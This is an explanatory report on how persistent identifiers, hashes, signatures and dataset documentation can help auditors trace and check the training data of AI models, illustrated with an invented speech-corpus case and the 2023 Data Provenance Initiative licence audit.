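# Persistent Identifiers and Provenance Metadata for Auditing AI Models

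## What an audit of a model's data must establish

A persistent identifier is a registered name for a digital object, such as a journal article's DOI, that should keep leading to the object after its web address changes. Provenance metadata record where an object came from, who made it and what people did to it afterwards. For datasets, Data Foundation's *Data Provenance in AI* (2025) also includes ownership, access and use over the data's whole life. Scholarly publishers already register DOIs, media companies attach signed histories to files under the C2PA standard, and sites that host datasets publish a descriptive page, called a dataset card, with each one.

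AI developers now need something similar. A language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text how to continue a text, but it contains no list of what it learned from. Auditors therefore have to use records kept outside the model, or tests of its behaviour, to try to establish which data went into it and whether the developer's account of them is right. It is not yet clear how much identifiers and metadata designed for papers and pictures can help.

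### How data gets into a model

Few developers publish the whole path their training data takes. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, did so for its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for most of the stages. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filtered them down to 38.8 billion. The filters first removed spam and adult sites by web address, then texts of unsuitable length, texts full of symbols or repetition, and texts that a classifier did not recognise as English.

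Removing duplicates reduced the count to 9.7 billion, and the method affects later attempts to trace a page. The team first removed exact copies, which made up two-thirds of the pool. It then removed near copies, such as an article that appears on several sites with different headers. From each cluster of near copies, it kept the one with the latest crawl date, which may not be the original publisher's. Finally, it cut long passages that recur across pages, which removed 14% of the remaining text. Many of these passages were headers and footers, and footers often contain copyright notices.

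To make the training data, the team then sorted the web pages by topic and estimated quality into 480 groups, discarded much of the lower-quality material, repeated some of the best up to seven times, and added scientific PDFs, code, mathematics and Wikipedia. The finished mix held 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Some of it had already passed through more than one earlier collection. The papers from the preprint server arXiv, for example, came from Proof-Pile-2, whose compilers had taken them from RedPajama.

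Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it better predicts each next token in the mix. The smaller Olmo 3 model trained on the whole mix, but the larger one stopped at 5.5 trillion tokens, so they learned from slightly different data despite sharing a named dataset. A further round of training on 100 billion tokens followed. It included synthetic question-and-answer pairs derived from Reddit and Wikipedia. These pairs may share little wording with their sources.

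Fine-tuning then turns this base model into an assistant, using much smaller datasets that contain sample answers to imitate, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems on which the training software rewards good solutions. Some developers also build on other models. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point to distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another's outputs, and to merging, which combines the parameters of several models into one. The new model then depends on everything used to make each of its parent models.

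A model's answer to a user may cite sources. The model can produce a citation from its parameters alone, or the surrounding software can search a collection of documents when the question arrives and add what it finds to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Operators can update that collection without changing the model, as Cesarano and Monperrus note, so even a perfect record of the training data would not cover it.

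### Three uses for the records

People want provenance records for different reasons. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) describes artists and writers who want consent, credit and payment, developers who need to know what they are training on, and regulators who cannot assess a model's risks without knowing its inputs.

One task is tracing sources, which means finding out which data shaped a model or which models a dataset shaped. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned images, contained more than a thousand confirmed items of child sexual abuse material. Developers had already trained Stable Diffusion and other image generators on it. The Observatory recommended withdrawing the models trained on the dataset where feasible. Nobody could list all of these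 models, and according to Cesarano and Monperrus, no software connected the dataset to the models built on it. A harder form of tracing is finding a document's influence, the difference it makes to the model, because a document can be in the training data and have almost no influence.

To check the attributions in a model's answers, an auditor would want to know whether each named source exists, whether it supports the statement, and whether the model drew on it. A real paper may support a statement even if the model never learned from it.

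The remaining use is testing what developers say about their data. *Apertus* (2025), on an open model from Switzerland, describes choosing fine-tuning datasets only where the licence expressly permits redistribution and commercial use, and leaving out those with restrictive or unclear terms. This claim is partly negative, and negative claims are harder to test. An auditor can show that a document was in the data by finding it once, but showing that it was absent requires some way of knowing that the list of documents is complete. According to *Training Witnesses* (2026), most statistical systems for checking training data can establish only that a developer used something. The paper proposes a method that can also show that something was not used.

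### An invented example: the Harbour Speech Corpus

This example is invented, but each step in it is ordinary. A university phonetics group records speakers of a coastal dialect and deposits the recordings and transcripts in the university's repository, which registers a DOI for them. The licence allows research and forbids commercial use. The group also publishes a paper about the corpus. A student elsewhere uploads a copy to a dataset hosting site, selects a licence that allows any use with attribution, and omits the DOI. A company merges the student's copy with thirty other speech datasets and converts every recording to a lower sampling rate. A developer fine-tunes a model on the merged collection. When a user asks the model about the dialect's vowels, its answer cites the group's paper.

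All three uses arise here. The university wants to know which models were trained on its recordings. The user wants to know whether the paper supports the answer. The developer sincerely but wrongly announces that all its fine-tuning data permit commercial use. The citation does not help the university much, because the model may have picked up the paper from a web page in pretraining, or the software may have retrieved it while answering, and neither would involve the recordings.

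Compilers often neglect or lose the original provenance when they merge hundreds of smaller datasets into large collections, which Longpre and colleagues call "datasets-of-datasets". The student's copy would pass a check of stated licences like the one in *Apertus*, but the Apertus team also required a fully documented collection procedure, which might have excluded the copy.

### Identity, integrity, stated history and evidence

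A record can supply up to four things, and most confusion about provenance comes from taking one of them for another.

| What a record can supply | What an auditor learns | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which object the record concerns | The DOI leads to the university's corpus |
| Integrity | Whether the object has changed | The student's files have the same hashes as the university's |
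| Stated history | What someone says happened to the object, or on what terms | The student's page gives a licence that allows commercial use |
| Evidence | Whether there is reason to believe the statement | The university's own licence contradicts the student's page |

Hashes are the usual tool for checking integrity. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The US standards institute, NIST, calls it a "condensed representation" of the data in its *Secure Hash Standard* (2012). With the common algorithm SHA-256, a hash is always 256 bits long, whether the file holds a sentence or a year of audio. Anyone who runs the algorithm on the same bytes gets the same hash, and any change to the bytes almost certainly gives a different one. Finding two different files with the same SHA-256 hash is, in NIST's terms, computationally infeasible. Because a hash depends on the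 exact bytes, files with nearly the same content can have entirely different hashes, as the company's original and converted recordings do. The Olmo 3 team used hashes to delete every exact copy, then removed another 3 billion documents by searching for near copies.

A digital signature ties a file to a signer, who has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may have. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signer's software typically hashes the file and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the file. If the signature is valid, the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes and cannot easily deny it later. The scheme fails if the private key leaks, and it is of little use to someone who does not know whose public key they have.

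Identifiers, hashes and signatures together can establish which object a record concerns, whether the object has changed, and who made which statement about its past, but not whether the statement is true. Kainan and Hershman (2026) explain in *Agentic process evidence*, a paper from the software company JFrog, that a valid signature shows that a configured signer produced the signed content. It does not show that the content includes every relevant fact or that its claims are true. If the student signs the hosting page, the licence is still wrong even though the signature verifies and the hashes match.

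*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, recommends that organisations hash their training data, have whoever makes a change sign the new version, and log every change in an append-only ledger. It also warns that the signed metadata creators attach to media files does not by itself let a consumer tell whether the content is "true".

*Attestream* (2026) shows the gap in a system built for AI training data. A provider delivers data to a customer, both sign for the delivery on a shared ledger, and the customer registers a hash of the model it trained. The ledger's software checks that the customer registered a hash, but it cannot check that the hash belongs to a model trained on the delivered data. A customer who registers a false hash has made a signed false statement that the provider can use as evidence against it. This makes the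 customer accountable, but it does not let an auditor establish what data the model was trained on.

An auditor can use a hash of the finished model file to detect later tampering, but not to check how the model was made. Cesarano and Monperrus imagine an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a sabotaged model. The cluster's attestation, its signed statement about the training run, would still be valid. An auditor who relies on it is therefore trusting whoever runs the signing system rather than the model itself.

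The problem in the invented case is easy to fix because the university's licence is still online for comparison, but someone auditing a training run rarely has a similar record to check.

### Why developers must keep training records at the time

An auditor can often check ordinary software without the maker's records by rebuilding the program from the same source code with the same tools and comparing hashes. A mismatch points to tampering. This does not work for training, because chips finish their work in a different order on each run, and the order in which a computer adds rounded numbers slightly affects the sum. These differences compound over millions of steps, so two runs on the same data and machines yield different parameters even without tampering, and a mismatch does not show tampering. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that training provenance "cannot be reconstructed after the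 fact" and that the record made at the time is the only authoritative account. They note that steps such as preprocessing can give identical results each time, so an auditor could rerun those steps and check the hashes if someone has kept the inputs and code. Only the training itself would then need to be verified by other means.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a developer can record as the run proceeds:

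- identifiers, versions and hashes of the datasets, and the rules for sampling from them
- the training scripts, their configuration and their exact version
- the software environment and the type of hardware
- the settings of the run, including the random seeds
- start and end times, a checksum of the logs, and hashes of the resulting files

Most of this information is easy to record during the run but laborious to recover later. *DenseOn with the LateOn* (2026), a paper on search models, had to track down 34 public sources, match their formats and rewrite the whole pipeline to recover the training mixture of an earlier model, mGTE. That was a favourable case, because the sources were public and still online. Web pages change and disappear, and a crawling service can alter its methods without announcing it.

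Good documentation does not remove the difficulty. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of experimental language models, reused the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, which is about as well documented as any corpus. Its developers found passages that the Olmo team had marked for removal without stating how to remove them, and left them in. The passages make up only 1.63% of the text but appear in 14.3% of the documents, so comparing the two corpora by document hash would show a mismatch in about one document in seven. The Olmo team describes its released mixes as reconstructions of what its runs sampled. They contain every token the runs used, but they include any document that contributed even one token.

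Auditors have far less to work with for most models. According to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), many developers who release a model's parameters withhold the exact data mixture, the filtering code, the order of training, the logs and the list of rejected sources. Without that list, it is hard to test a developer's claim to have excluded something. The search-model developers addressed this problem by labeling each of 1.4 billion text pairs with its filtering results, deleting none, and releasing the whole set along with the smaller part they trained on.

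The speech corpus would have needed much less. If the company had noted the address and hash of the student's copy when it merged the thirty-one datasets, an auditor could trace the collection to the hosting page and start asking about the licence. The recordings no longer match the student's files by hash because they were converted to a lower sampling rate, and nobody could recover the missing note from the finished model.

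## Persistent identifiers: DOIs, ORCID iDs and identifiers computed from content

If the company had made a note about the student's copy, it would have included a web address and a hash. A web address stops working when somebody moves or deletes the page, and a hash can confirm that a file is the right one only after somebody has found it. Publishers began to tackle dead addresses in the late 1990s by registering DOIs for their articles, and many data repositories now register them too.

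### What happens when someone follows a DOI

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a paper on auditing models that developers have shrunk to run more cheaply, gives 10.5281/zenodo.21939143 as the DOI of its data. The prefix, 10.5281, belongs to Zenodo, a research repository at CERN. Zenodo chose the suffix after the slash, which can be any string that is unique under its prefix, according to IANA's *Namespace Registration for Digital Object Identifier (DOI)* (2023). Zenodo registers its DOIs through DataCite, an agency that mostly serves data repositories. Crossref does the same for journal publishers, and EIDR for film and television.

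The DOI Foundation's *DOI Resolution Documentation* and an older handbook chapter, the DOI Foundation's *Resolution* (2017), describe what happens when a reader clicks on a DOI:

1. The browser contacts doi.org, a server that the DOI Foundation maintains as a gateway.
2. The server looks the name up in the Handle System, a distributed database. A central registry lists which service stores the names under each prefix, and that service returns the record for this DOI.
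3. The server reads a web address from the record and redirects the browser to it. The sample record in the documentation has only two entries: the address, dated 2004, and the permissions for changing the record.
4. The browser opens the address, which is usually a landing page that describes the object and links to its files.

Software can request the description registered with a DOI as structured data from the registration agency, without going through the landing page, which makes large-scale checks practical. doi.org returns an error for an unregistered DOI, so a lookup is an easy first test for invented citations.

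None of these steps examines the object itself. The sample record holds an address but no hash of the data, so a working DOI shows only that someone registered the name and that its address still leads somewhere. IANA describes a DOI as a "digital identifier of an object" rather than an identifier of a digital object, because the thing it names may be physical or abstract.

### What the metadata can say about versions and sources

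An auditor will usually care more about the description registered with a DOI than about the redirect. In version 4.7 of its metadata schema, DataCite (2026) requires six items: the identifier, creator, title, publisher, year and type of resource. Registrants who lack one of the descriptive items can enter a standard code, such as ":unkn" for unknown. The licence is optional, and so is the field for related objects, which could connect a dataset to whatever people made from it, though DataCite strongly recommends including related objects.

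Each entry in that field names another object and the relation to it. DataCite's *Connecting to Works* lists 39 relations, of which these matter most here:

| Relation | Meaning | Use in the speech corpus example |
|---|---|---|
| IsNewVersionOf | A is an updated edition of B | The university corrects its transcripts and releases them again |
| IsVersionOf | A is one version of B, which stands for the whole series | Release 1.0 points to a DOI for the corpus in general |
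| IsDerivedFrom | A is based on B | The company's merged collection points to each of its 31 sources |
| IsIdenticalTo | A is the same as B but in another place | The student's copy points to the university's original |
| IsVariantFormOf | A is a different form of the same thing | The recordings at the lower sampling rate point to the originals |

Most relations have an inverse, such as IsSourceOf for IsDerivedFrom, but registrants control only their own records. The company could declare that its collection derives from the university's corpus, but only the university could add the IsSourceOf entry, and it has no reason to know about the company. To find everything built on the corpus, an auditor would have to search other people's records for the university's DOI. That search would find only the derivatives whose makers registered a DOI and filled in an optional field, and the student did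 neither.

If registrants recorded these relations diligently, sources would be much easier to trace. The relations have existed for years, so the obstacle is mostly that nobody is required to use them.

### Who guarantees that a DOI will last

A DOI's persistence comes from what IANA's text calls the system's "social infrastructure, policies and agreements", not from its technology. Under its contract with the DOI Foundation, a registration agency that stops maintaining its records must let another agency take them over. The registrant must update the record when the object moves, and under the DOI Foundation's handbook chapter, nobody else may do so without the registrant's authority. A DOI therefore breaks when a repository reorganises its site and forgets to update the record, even if every other part of the system works. These arrangements protect the record and the link, but the repository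 is responsible for keeping the data.

Ordinary links, which lack such arrangements, can break or lead to changed content. *The Rise of Open Science* (2023) tested the links to data and methods that it found in scientific papers. About 15% of those from 2011 had problems, compared with fewer than 5% of those from 2021. The test relied on server status codes, so it detected missing pages but not changed content. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) cites an earlier study of references in theses, in which 23% of the links were dead and roughly half led to content that had changed. Changed content is worse for an audit than a dead link, because an auditor who gets an error knows that something is wrong, but one who gets a different dataset at the right address may not.

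### How many models and datasets have a DOI

DOIs are common in research publishing. There were about 275 million in 2023, according to IANA's text, and DCMI, a metadata standards body, now puts the total above 300 million. DataCite (2025) announced its 100 millionth DOI in October 2025.

DOIs are rare where developers exchange AI models. Hugging Face is the largest public site for this, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found 1.86 million models there. Owners of a model or dataset can request a DOI by pressing a button. A Hugging Face list of models with DOIs includes numbers from 0003, for the early open model BLOOM, to at least 5964. If the site numbers its DOIs in order, it had issued about six thousand when it compiled the list. That is at most about one for every 300 models in the study, since some may have gone to datasets. Hugging Face says the site has since grown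 to more than two million models.

This may be partly because owners who press the button can no longer delete, rename or hide the item without asking the company's support staff, as Hugging Face's *Digital Object Identifier (DOI)* warns. In *Locked by DOI model*, the user tomson104 had pressed the button by accident on a model that could not be public, and a staff member told the user to send an email. The restriction is useful to auditors, since an owner can otherwise remove a dataset when someone asks about it.

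### What an ORCID iD establishes about a person

An ORCID iD is a sixteen-character identifier for a researcher, much as a DOI is an identifier for an article. It distinguishes people who have the same name and stays the same when someone changes theirs. Anyone can create one for free. An iD on a dataset's record therefore links the dataset to an account, and how much it shows about the person depends on what is in the account and who put it there.

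Researchers can add their own employment, education and publications to their ORCID records, and ORCID (2022) marks these entries as self-asserted. With the researcher's permission, member organisations can also add entries, which ORCID calls "Trust Markers". Universities add affiliations, publishers and repositories add works, and funders add grants. According to PhysioNet's *Trust Markers with ORCID* (2022), staff at PhysioNet, which distributes medical datasets such as MIMIC, look for these markers when they verify the identity of people who ask for access.

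A marker on a dataset is weaker evidence than a marker on a job. DataCite's *Why don't my works have a trust marker in ORCID* explains that an entry gets a green tick if DataCite adds it automatically and none if the researcher adds the same DOI by hand. DataCite can add an entry automatically whenever the DOI's metadata list the researcher's iD as a creator. If the student in the invented example deposited the copied recordings in a repository and entered their own iD as creator, DataCite would add the recordings to the student's ORCID record with a tick. The tick would show that DataCite sent the entry, but not that the student made the recordings.

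Affiliations added by institutions are a better guide, because a university knows whom it employs. However, a joint study of 9,720 institutions by SCImago Labs and ORCID found that they still make up a small share of ORCID records.

### Identifiers that anyone can compute

No one has to register an identifier computed from content. Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code, developed one for software, the SoftWare Hash IDentifier (SWHID), which became the international standard ISO/IEC 18670 in April 2025. The SWHID for a file is "swh:1:cnt:" followed by a hash of the file's contents, where "cnt" stands for content. The SWHID Working Group's *International Standard for Software Artifact Identification* also covers directories, commits (recorded sets of changes), releases and snapshots of a whole project.

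Software computes a directory's identifier from the names and identifiers of the files in it, and a commit's identifier from the identifiers of its top directory and the commits before it. Changing one character in a file therefore changes the identifiers of that file, every directory above it and every later commit, so a single commit identifier can specify the exact state of an entire project and its history. The Standards Council of Canada's *ISO/IEC 18670:2025* (2025) explains that anybody with a copy of the content can compute and verify its identifier without a registry or central authority.

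Identifiers computed from content also work for private code. In Software Heritage's *One Year of SWHID as the ISO/IEC 18670 International Standard* (2026), project ambassador Agustín Benito Bethencourt describes a demonstration in which a customer checks that proprietary software matches the identifiers its supplier listed. An auditor with access to a developer's private files could check them the same way.

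An identifier of this sort cannot be used to retrieve a file unless someone keeps the file. Software Heritage does this for public code, and counts 26 billion source files and 5 billion revisions in its archive. The main release of The Stack v2, a large corpus of code for training models, contains SWHIDs instead of the files, and users download the files from the archive. They can then check that they received exactly the bytes that the compilers listed.

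An identifier computed from content changes whenever somebody reformats the text, which can be a problem. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) call pieces of code that differ only in spacing, comments and layout "exact clones". A programmer would consider them the same code, but each has its own SWHID. A script that replaces tabs with spaces in a million files produces a million new identifiers, and nothing in them links them to the old ones. The company's conversion of the speech recordings had the same effect.

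### What a similarity code gives up

The International Standard Content Code (ISCC), which ISO published as ISO 24138 in May 2024, is designed so that similar files can have similar codes. As with a SWHID, anyone can compute an ISCC from a file. NISO's *Introducing the Newest ISO Identifier Standard* (2024), a letter from the US standards body for libraries and publishers, gives the example of an e-book with one edited page. The original and edited files have unrelated ordinary hashes, but comparing their ISCCs gives a statistical estimate of how similar they are.

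ISCC uses its own method for each medium, but minhashing, a textbook method for text, illustrates the trade-off. Software cuts each document into short overlapping strings of characters and runs every string through 64 different hash functions. It keeps one bit of the smallest result from each function, which gives a 64-bit code. Let J be the number of strings that two documents share, divided by the number that occur in either. Each function gives both documents the same smallest result with probability J. When the results differ, the bits still agree half the time by chance, so each bit agrees with probability (1 + J)/2. Identical documents agree on all 64 bits, unrelated ones on about 32, and a pair with J = 0.9 on about 61.

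If an auditor searches the 9.7 billion documents left in the Olmo 3 pool after deduplication and counts any document with at least 48 matching bits as a copy, about 4 in 100,000 unrelated documents will match by chance. That is roughly 375,000 false matches for each document looked up. Raising the threshold to 60 bits removes practically all of these, but the auditor then misses about one in five genuine copies with J = 0.9. Longer codes reduce the problem but do not eliminate it, and they require more storage and computing.

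A similarity code is also poor evidence of integrity. If an edit leaves J at 0.99, the two 64-bit codes are identical almost three times in four, and deleting one "not" from a licence is a smaller edit than that. An ISCC has other components too, and NISO's letter says it can support integrity checks, but the similarity component cannot do so alone.

No central body manages ISCCs or keeps authoritative metadata about the files they describe, so there is no official record of who made a file or on what terms. NISO's letter argues that registries such as the DOI system will therefore survive, because their value lies in the curated link between a name and a description. It adds that some things, such as a person or a journal that is still being published, are hard to hash at all. *The International Standard Content Code (ISCC)*, from TIB, the German national library of science and technology,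 similarly distinguishes the ISCC, which refers to the media file, from established identifiers, which refer to the work as a product. Auditors will often need both kinds of identifier.

### Proposals for new AI identifiers

*What is AIDOI?*, from Hamad Bin Khalifa University, proposes a separate identifier for AI models, datasets, workflows and outputs, with compulsory fields for dataset sources, model provenance and the ratio of AI to human contribution. DOIs can already name any object, and Hugging Face registers them for models, although the paper describes a standard DOI as a name for a static document or dataset. The compulsory fields are the new part, and they would close the gap that DataCite's optional fields leave. However, registrants would still fill them in themselves. The proposal includes a validation step, but describes it only as recording ownership and lineage, without explaining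 how anyone would check them.

Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *AI Model Passport*, address that weakness by having software collect the metadata while people prepare the data and train the model. They tried it on a model that outlines lesions in prostate scans, using data from more than 14,300 patients. To limit storage, the passport covers only the final model, not the other training runs. This is reasonable for a hospital that wants to know what it is using, but an auditor might want the discarded runs, which could show that a developer had a dataset and tried training on it.

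### Hard case: a dataset edited under the same DOI

Suppose two speakers withdraw their consent and the university deletes their recordings from the dataset but keeps the same DOI. A developer who trained on the earlier files correctly reports that DOI. An auditor follows it, downloads the current files and finds that their hashes differ from those in the developer's log. The mismatch could mean that the developer altered the data, that the university did, or that the log is false.

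The university has not broken any rule. DataCite's *Versioning* recommends a new DOI for major changes, allows the existing DOI to be kept for minor ones, and leaves each data steward to decide which changes are major. Web guidance that the Research Data Alliance reproduces reports no consensus on when a changed dataset becomes a different dataset.

Repositories differ in how their DOIs handle new versions. According to The Turing Way, a guide to reproducible research, a DOI on the Open Science Framework always points to the current state. Figshare's *How versioning works* describes a base DOI that leads to the latest version, with earlier versions still available. Since May 2017, Zenodo has given each version of the files its own DOI, along with a "concept DOI" that stands for all the versions together (Nielsen, 2017, *Zenodo now supports DOI versioning!*). If a developer cites only the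 concept DOI, an auditor learns very little about which files the model was trained on.

Even a version DOI may not fix a record's metadata. CERN's *DOI versioning*, the help page for the laboratory's own repository, says depositors can edit metadata without creating a new version. The licence is part of the metadata, so its terms could change while the files and the DOI stay the same. An auditor who knows the download date can check DataCite's log of changes to its metadata records.

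The best available practice is to give several identifiers together. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* lists its version DOI, the concept DOI, a SHA-256 hash of its software environment, and the DOI of a superseded release so that readers who hold the old one can recognise it. Adding a hash for every data file would settle the university's case if somebody also kept the old files, though perhaps nobody should keep them when consent has been withdrawn.

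### Hard case: a dataset that is only a list of addresses

LAION-5B, the dataset in which the Stanford Internet Observatory found the abuse material, is a list of about five billion web addresses of images, with their captions. LAION, a German non-profit, published the list without the images, which developers downloaded themselves.

The list is an ordinary file that could have a DOI and a hash, but even if both were valid, an auditor could learn little from them about what a model was trained on. Two developers who download from identical lists a year apart will get different images, because some addresses will have stopped working and others will lead to new content. Someone who buys a lapsed domain can choose the new image. An auditor would need to know which list each developer used, when the downloads ran, which of them succeeded, and the hash of every image received.

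Like LAION, The Stack v2 is a list, but its entries are hashes of files held in an archive. A user who retrieves a file and checks it against its hash either has the original or knows that something failed. A download from one of LAION's addresses can succeed and return the wrong image.

LAION used identifiers computed from content to repair LAION-5B. The Observatory had searched the dataset partly with PhotoDNA, which computes codes for matching similar images. LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023, compared its entries with hash lists from child protection organisations, and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. With hash lists, investigators can recognise known illegal images without sharing them.

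LAION removed 2,236 links, fewer than one in two million, a tiny change by volume but a major one by any other standard. A rule that based new DOIs on the amount of changed data would have let the two lists share a name. The new name doesn't affect the copies of the old list that developers already hold, or the models they trained with it. If a developer recorded only "LAION-5B", an auditor could at least tell that the model was trained before the cleaned list came out or without using it. If the developer recorded nothing, the auditor has the same problem as the Observatory, which was that nobody could list the affected models.

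### Hard case: one document in ten slightly different copies

A news agency's article might appear on ten websites, with different headlines, adverts and cuts. A corpus that includes all ten copies holds ten addresses and ten hashes for the article, but probably no DOI, since few web pages have one. A compiler who removes near copies keeps only one of the ten. The Olmo 3 team kept the copy with the latest crawl date, and under that rule the remaining copy may well come from a site that only reprinted the article. In that case, if the agency searches the corpus for its own domain, it won't find the article and may wrongly conclude that it is absent.

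A similarity code can group the ten copies, but somebody has to choose a threshold, because each copy may closely resemble the next while the tenth shares only a few paragraphs with the first. Registered names have a milder form of this problem. ISBNs, which lawyers use to specify the books in some copyright disputes, differ between the hardback and paperback of the same novel.

The number of documents depends on what the auditor wants to find out. If the agency asked developers not to use its article, the request covers every copy, so an identifier for the work is the right one. An auditor checking whether an attacker altered one of the copies needs the exact bytes of that copy. Checking the licence requires identifying both the work and the copy, because the terms printed on a reprint may be wrong, as the student's were. A corpus that recorded the hash and address of every copy, including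 those it discarded, would serve all three purposes, and the extra records would take up little space compared with the text.

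## Dataset cards and other written documentation

A list of hashes and addresses would show an auditor which files went into a corpus such as the Harbour Speech Corpus, but not who recorded the speakers, whether they consented, or what the licence allows. Somebody has to write those things down, and software can check only a few of them.

### What each kind of document records

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, a list of questions that a dataset's creators answer in prose. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists its headings as motivation, composition, collection process, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Data statements, a similar format for language data, also record who the speakers and annotators were. Both formats suit a reader who wants to understand one dataset, but someone combining hundreds cannot easily search or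 merge the documents.

On a hosting site such as Hugging Face, whoever uploads a dataset writes its card. The card has a header with short entries such as licence and language, followed by free text that may use the datasheet's headings. Software reads the header, and the site displays the licence from it. Model cards work the same way, with header fields for the training datasets and the base model.

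Croissant is a standard machine-readable format for dataset metadata, and Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML all support it. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) counts 30 fields in version 1.1. Ten are general, such as name, creator and licence. The other twenty are Responsible AI fields, which cover things such as how the data was collected and annotated, over what period, and what its limitations are. Hosting sites can work out a dataset's structure from its files, but most Responsible AI information has to come from people or from a paper. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, made these Responsible AI fields compulsory for dataset submissions in 2026.

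A software bill of materials lists a program's components and their licences. An AI bill of materials extends the list to a model's datasets, base model, settings and known limitations, usually in CycloneDX or SPDX format. Some tools write and sign the bill during training, which protects it from later changes. Others assemble it afterwards from the model card, so it can contain only what the card's author supplied.

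### A card for the invented corpus

This is what the student's card for the Harbour Speech Corpus might look like, with what software could check in each field.

| Field | The student's entry | What software could check |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Harbour Speech Corpus | Whether other datasets have the same name |
| Creator | The student's username | Whether the account exists |
| Licence | CC BY 4.0 | Whether this is a recognised licence |
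| Language | English | Roughly, with a language classifier |
| Size | 1,240 recordings, 38 hours | Fully, by counting |
| File hashes | One SHA-256 hash per file | Fully, by recomputing them |
| Derived from | Blank | Only that it is blank |
| Collection | "Interviews with local speakers" | Almost nothing |
| Speakers' consent | Blank | Only that it is blank |
| Limitations | "Some background noise" | The noise, but not what the student left out |

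Software can fully check only the size and the hashes, which are correct because the student copied the files exactly. The wrong licence also passes because CC BY 4.0 is a real licence. If the student had entered the university's DOI under "Derived from", software could have compared the two licences and reported the conflict. Without the DOI, an auditor could still search for the hashes, but would find the original dataset only if the university had published its hashes.

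### The 2023 audit of fine-tuning data

The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer project of lawyers and machine learning researchers, conducted the best-known audit of dataset documentation in 2023. It covered 44 widely used collections of fine-tuning data, which together contained 1,858 datasets. Some collections were a single dataset, while others, such as the Flan Collection, combined hundreds.

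For each dataset, the annotators looked for the licence that the author had chosen:

1. They gathered every licence reported for the dataset on GitHub, arXiv, Hugging Face and Papers with Code (a site that linked papers to code and data), and in the collection itself.
2. They looked for a licence that the authors had given to the data and not just to the accompanying code. A Hugging Face label counted only if the dataset's creator had uploaded it.
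3. They recorded the type of licence: a common one such as MIT, a custom one, a form for requesting permission, or "unspecified" if they found none.
4. They sorted the licences by whether they allow commercial use, require attribution, and require derivatives to carry the same terms ("share-alike"). Where a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest terms.
5. They added details that a company's lawyers might weigh, such as the original source of the text, who created the dataset and how many others use it.

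The hosting sites listed no licence for about 70% of the datasets (72% on GitHub, 70% on Papers with Code and 69% on Hugging Face). The annotators reduced this share to about 30%, so in most of these cases the datasets' creators had stated a licence elsewhere.

Mahari and colleagues also report that 66% of the Hugging Face licences they analysed fell in a different use category from the author's own. This figure includes missing labels. The audit's detailed counts give a slightly lower total, 65%, and show what it consists of:

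| Author's licence | Datasets | Hugging Face agreed | Hugging Face showed none | Hugging Face showed another category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use allowed | 856 | 176 | 677 | 3 |
| None found | 570 | 395 | (counted as agreement) | 175 |
| Non-commercial | 352 | 80 | 152 | 120 |
| Academic use only | 80 | 4 | 65 | 11 |
| Total | 1,858 | 655 | 894 | 309 |

Three-quarters of the mismatches were omissions. Wrong labels may matter more than missing ones, because a cautious developer avoids a dataset with no licence but trusts one with a permissive label. Hugging Face labelled 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use. The annotators agreed with 176 of these labels, found no licence from the author for 164 datasets, and found that the author's terms forbade commercial use of the other 122.

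Some of those 122 depend on how the annotators classified OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' outputs to develop competing models. The annotators treated these terms, which made up 12.3% of all the licences recorded, as a non-commercial licence. The paper acknowledges that people dispute whether the terms bind someone who only downloads a dataset containing such outputs. The annotators also did not check whether dataset authors had the right to license text taken from elsewhere.

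Respecting the licences means giving up some of the most varied data, which gives developers a reason not to check them too closely. The restricted datasets covered an average of 3.4 kinds of task, against 1.7 for the commercially usable ones.

### Omission

Blank fields are still common in later, larger counts. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, collected the metadata of 554,300 Hugging Face datasets on 1 December 2025. The data type, such as text or images, was available for 78.3% of them, the task for 12.9% and the language for 10.2%. Datasets with no stated type made up 22% of the total but 51% of the storage.

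That study does not report licences. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier count in which 74.7% of Hugging Face datasets had no recognisable licence tag, close to the Initiative's figure, and a finding that only 7.1% of models on the site declare their training datasets. Many uploads are probably experiments that nobody else uses, so these averages may understate how well important datasets are documented.

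*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, July 2026) used a tool from OWASP, a software security organisation, to generate a bill of materials for each of 97,940 models, all with more than 100 downloads. The bills listed at least one training dataset for 39% of the models and a licence for 73%. They listed a dataset for 65% of the models whose cards linked to a paper, compared with 35% of the rest.

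The tool also scores each bill out of 100. The average was 54.31, but this overstates how complete the bills are, because every model got 20 points for fields the tool writes itself, such as the file's format, version and serial number. The model-card fields, which cover limitations, safety and datasets, were on average only 19.5% complete. Almost every bill had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions were more than placeholder text.

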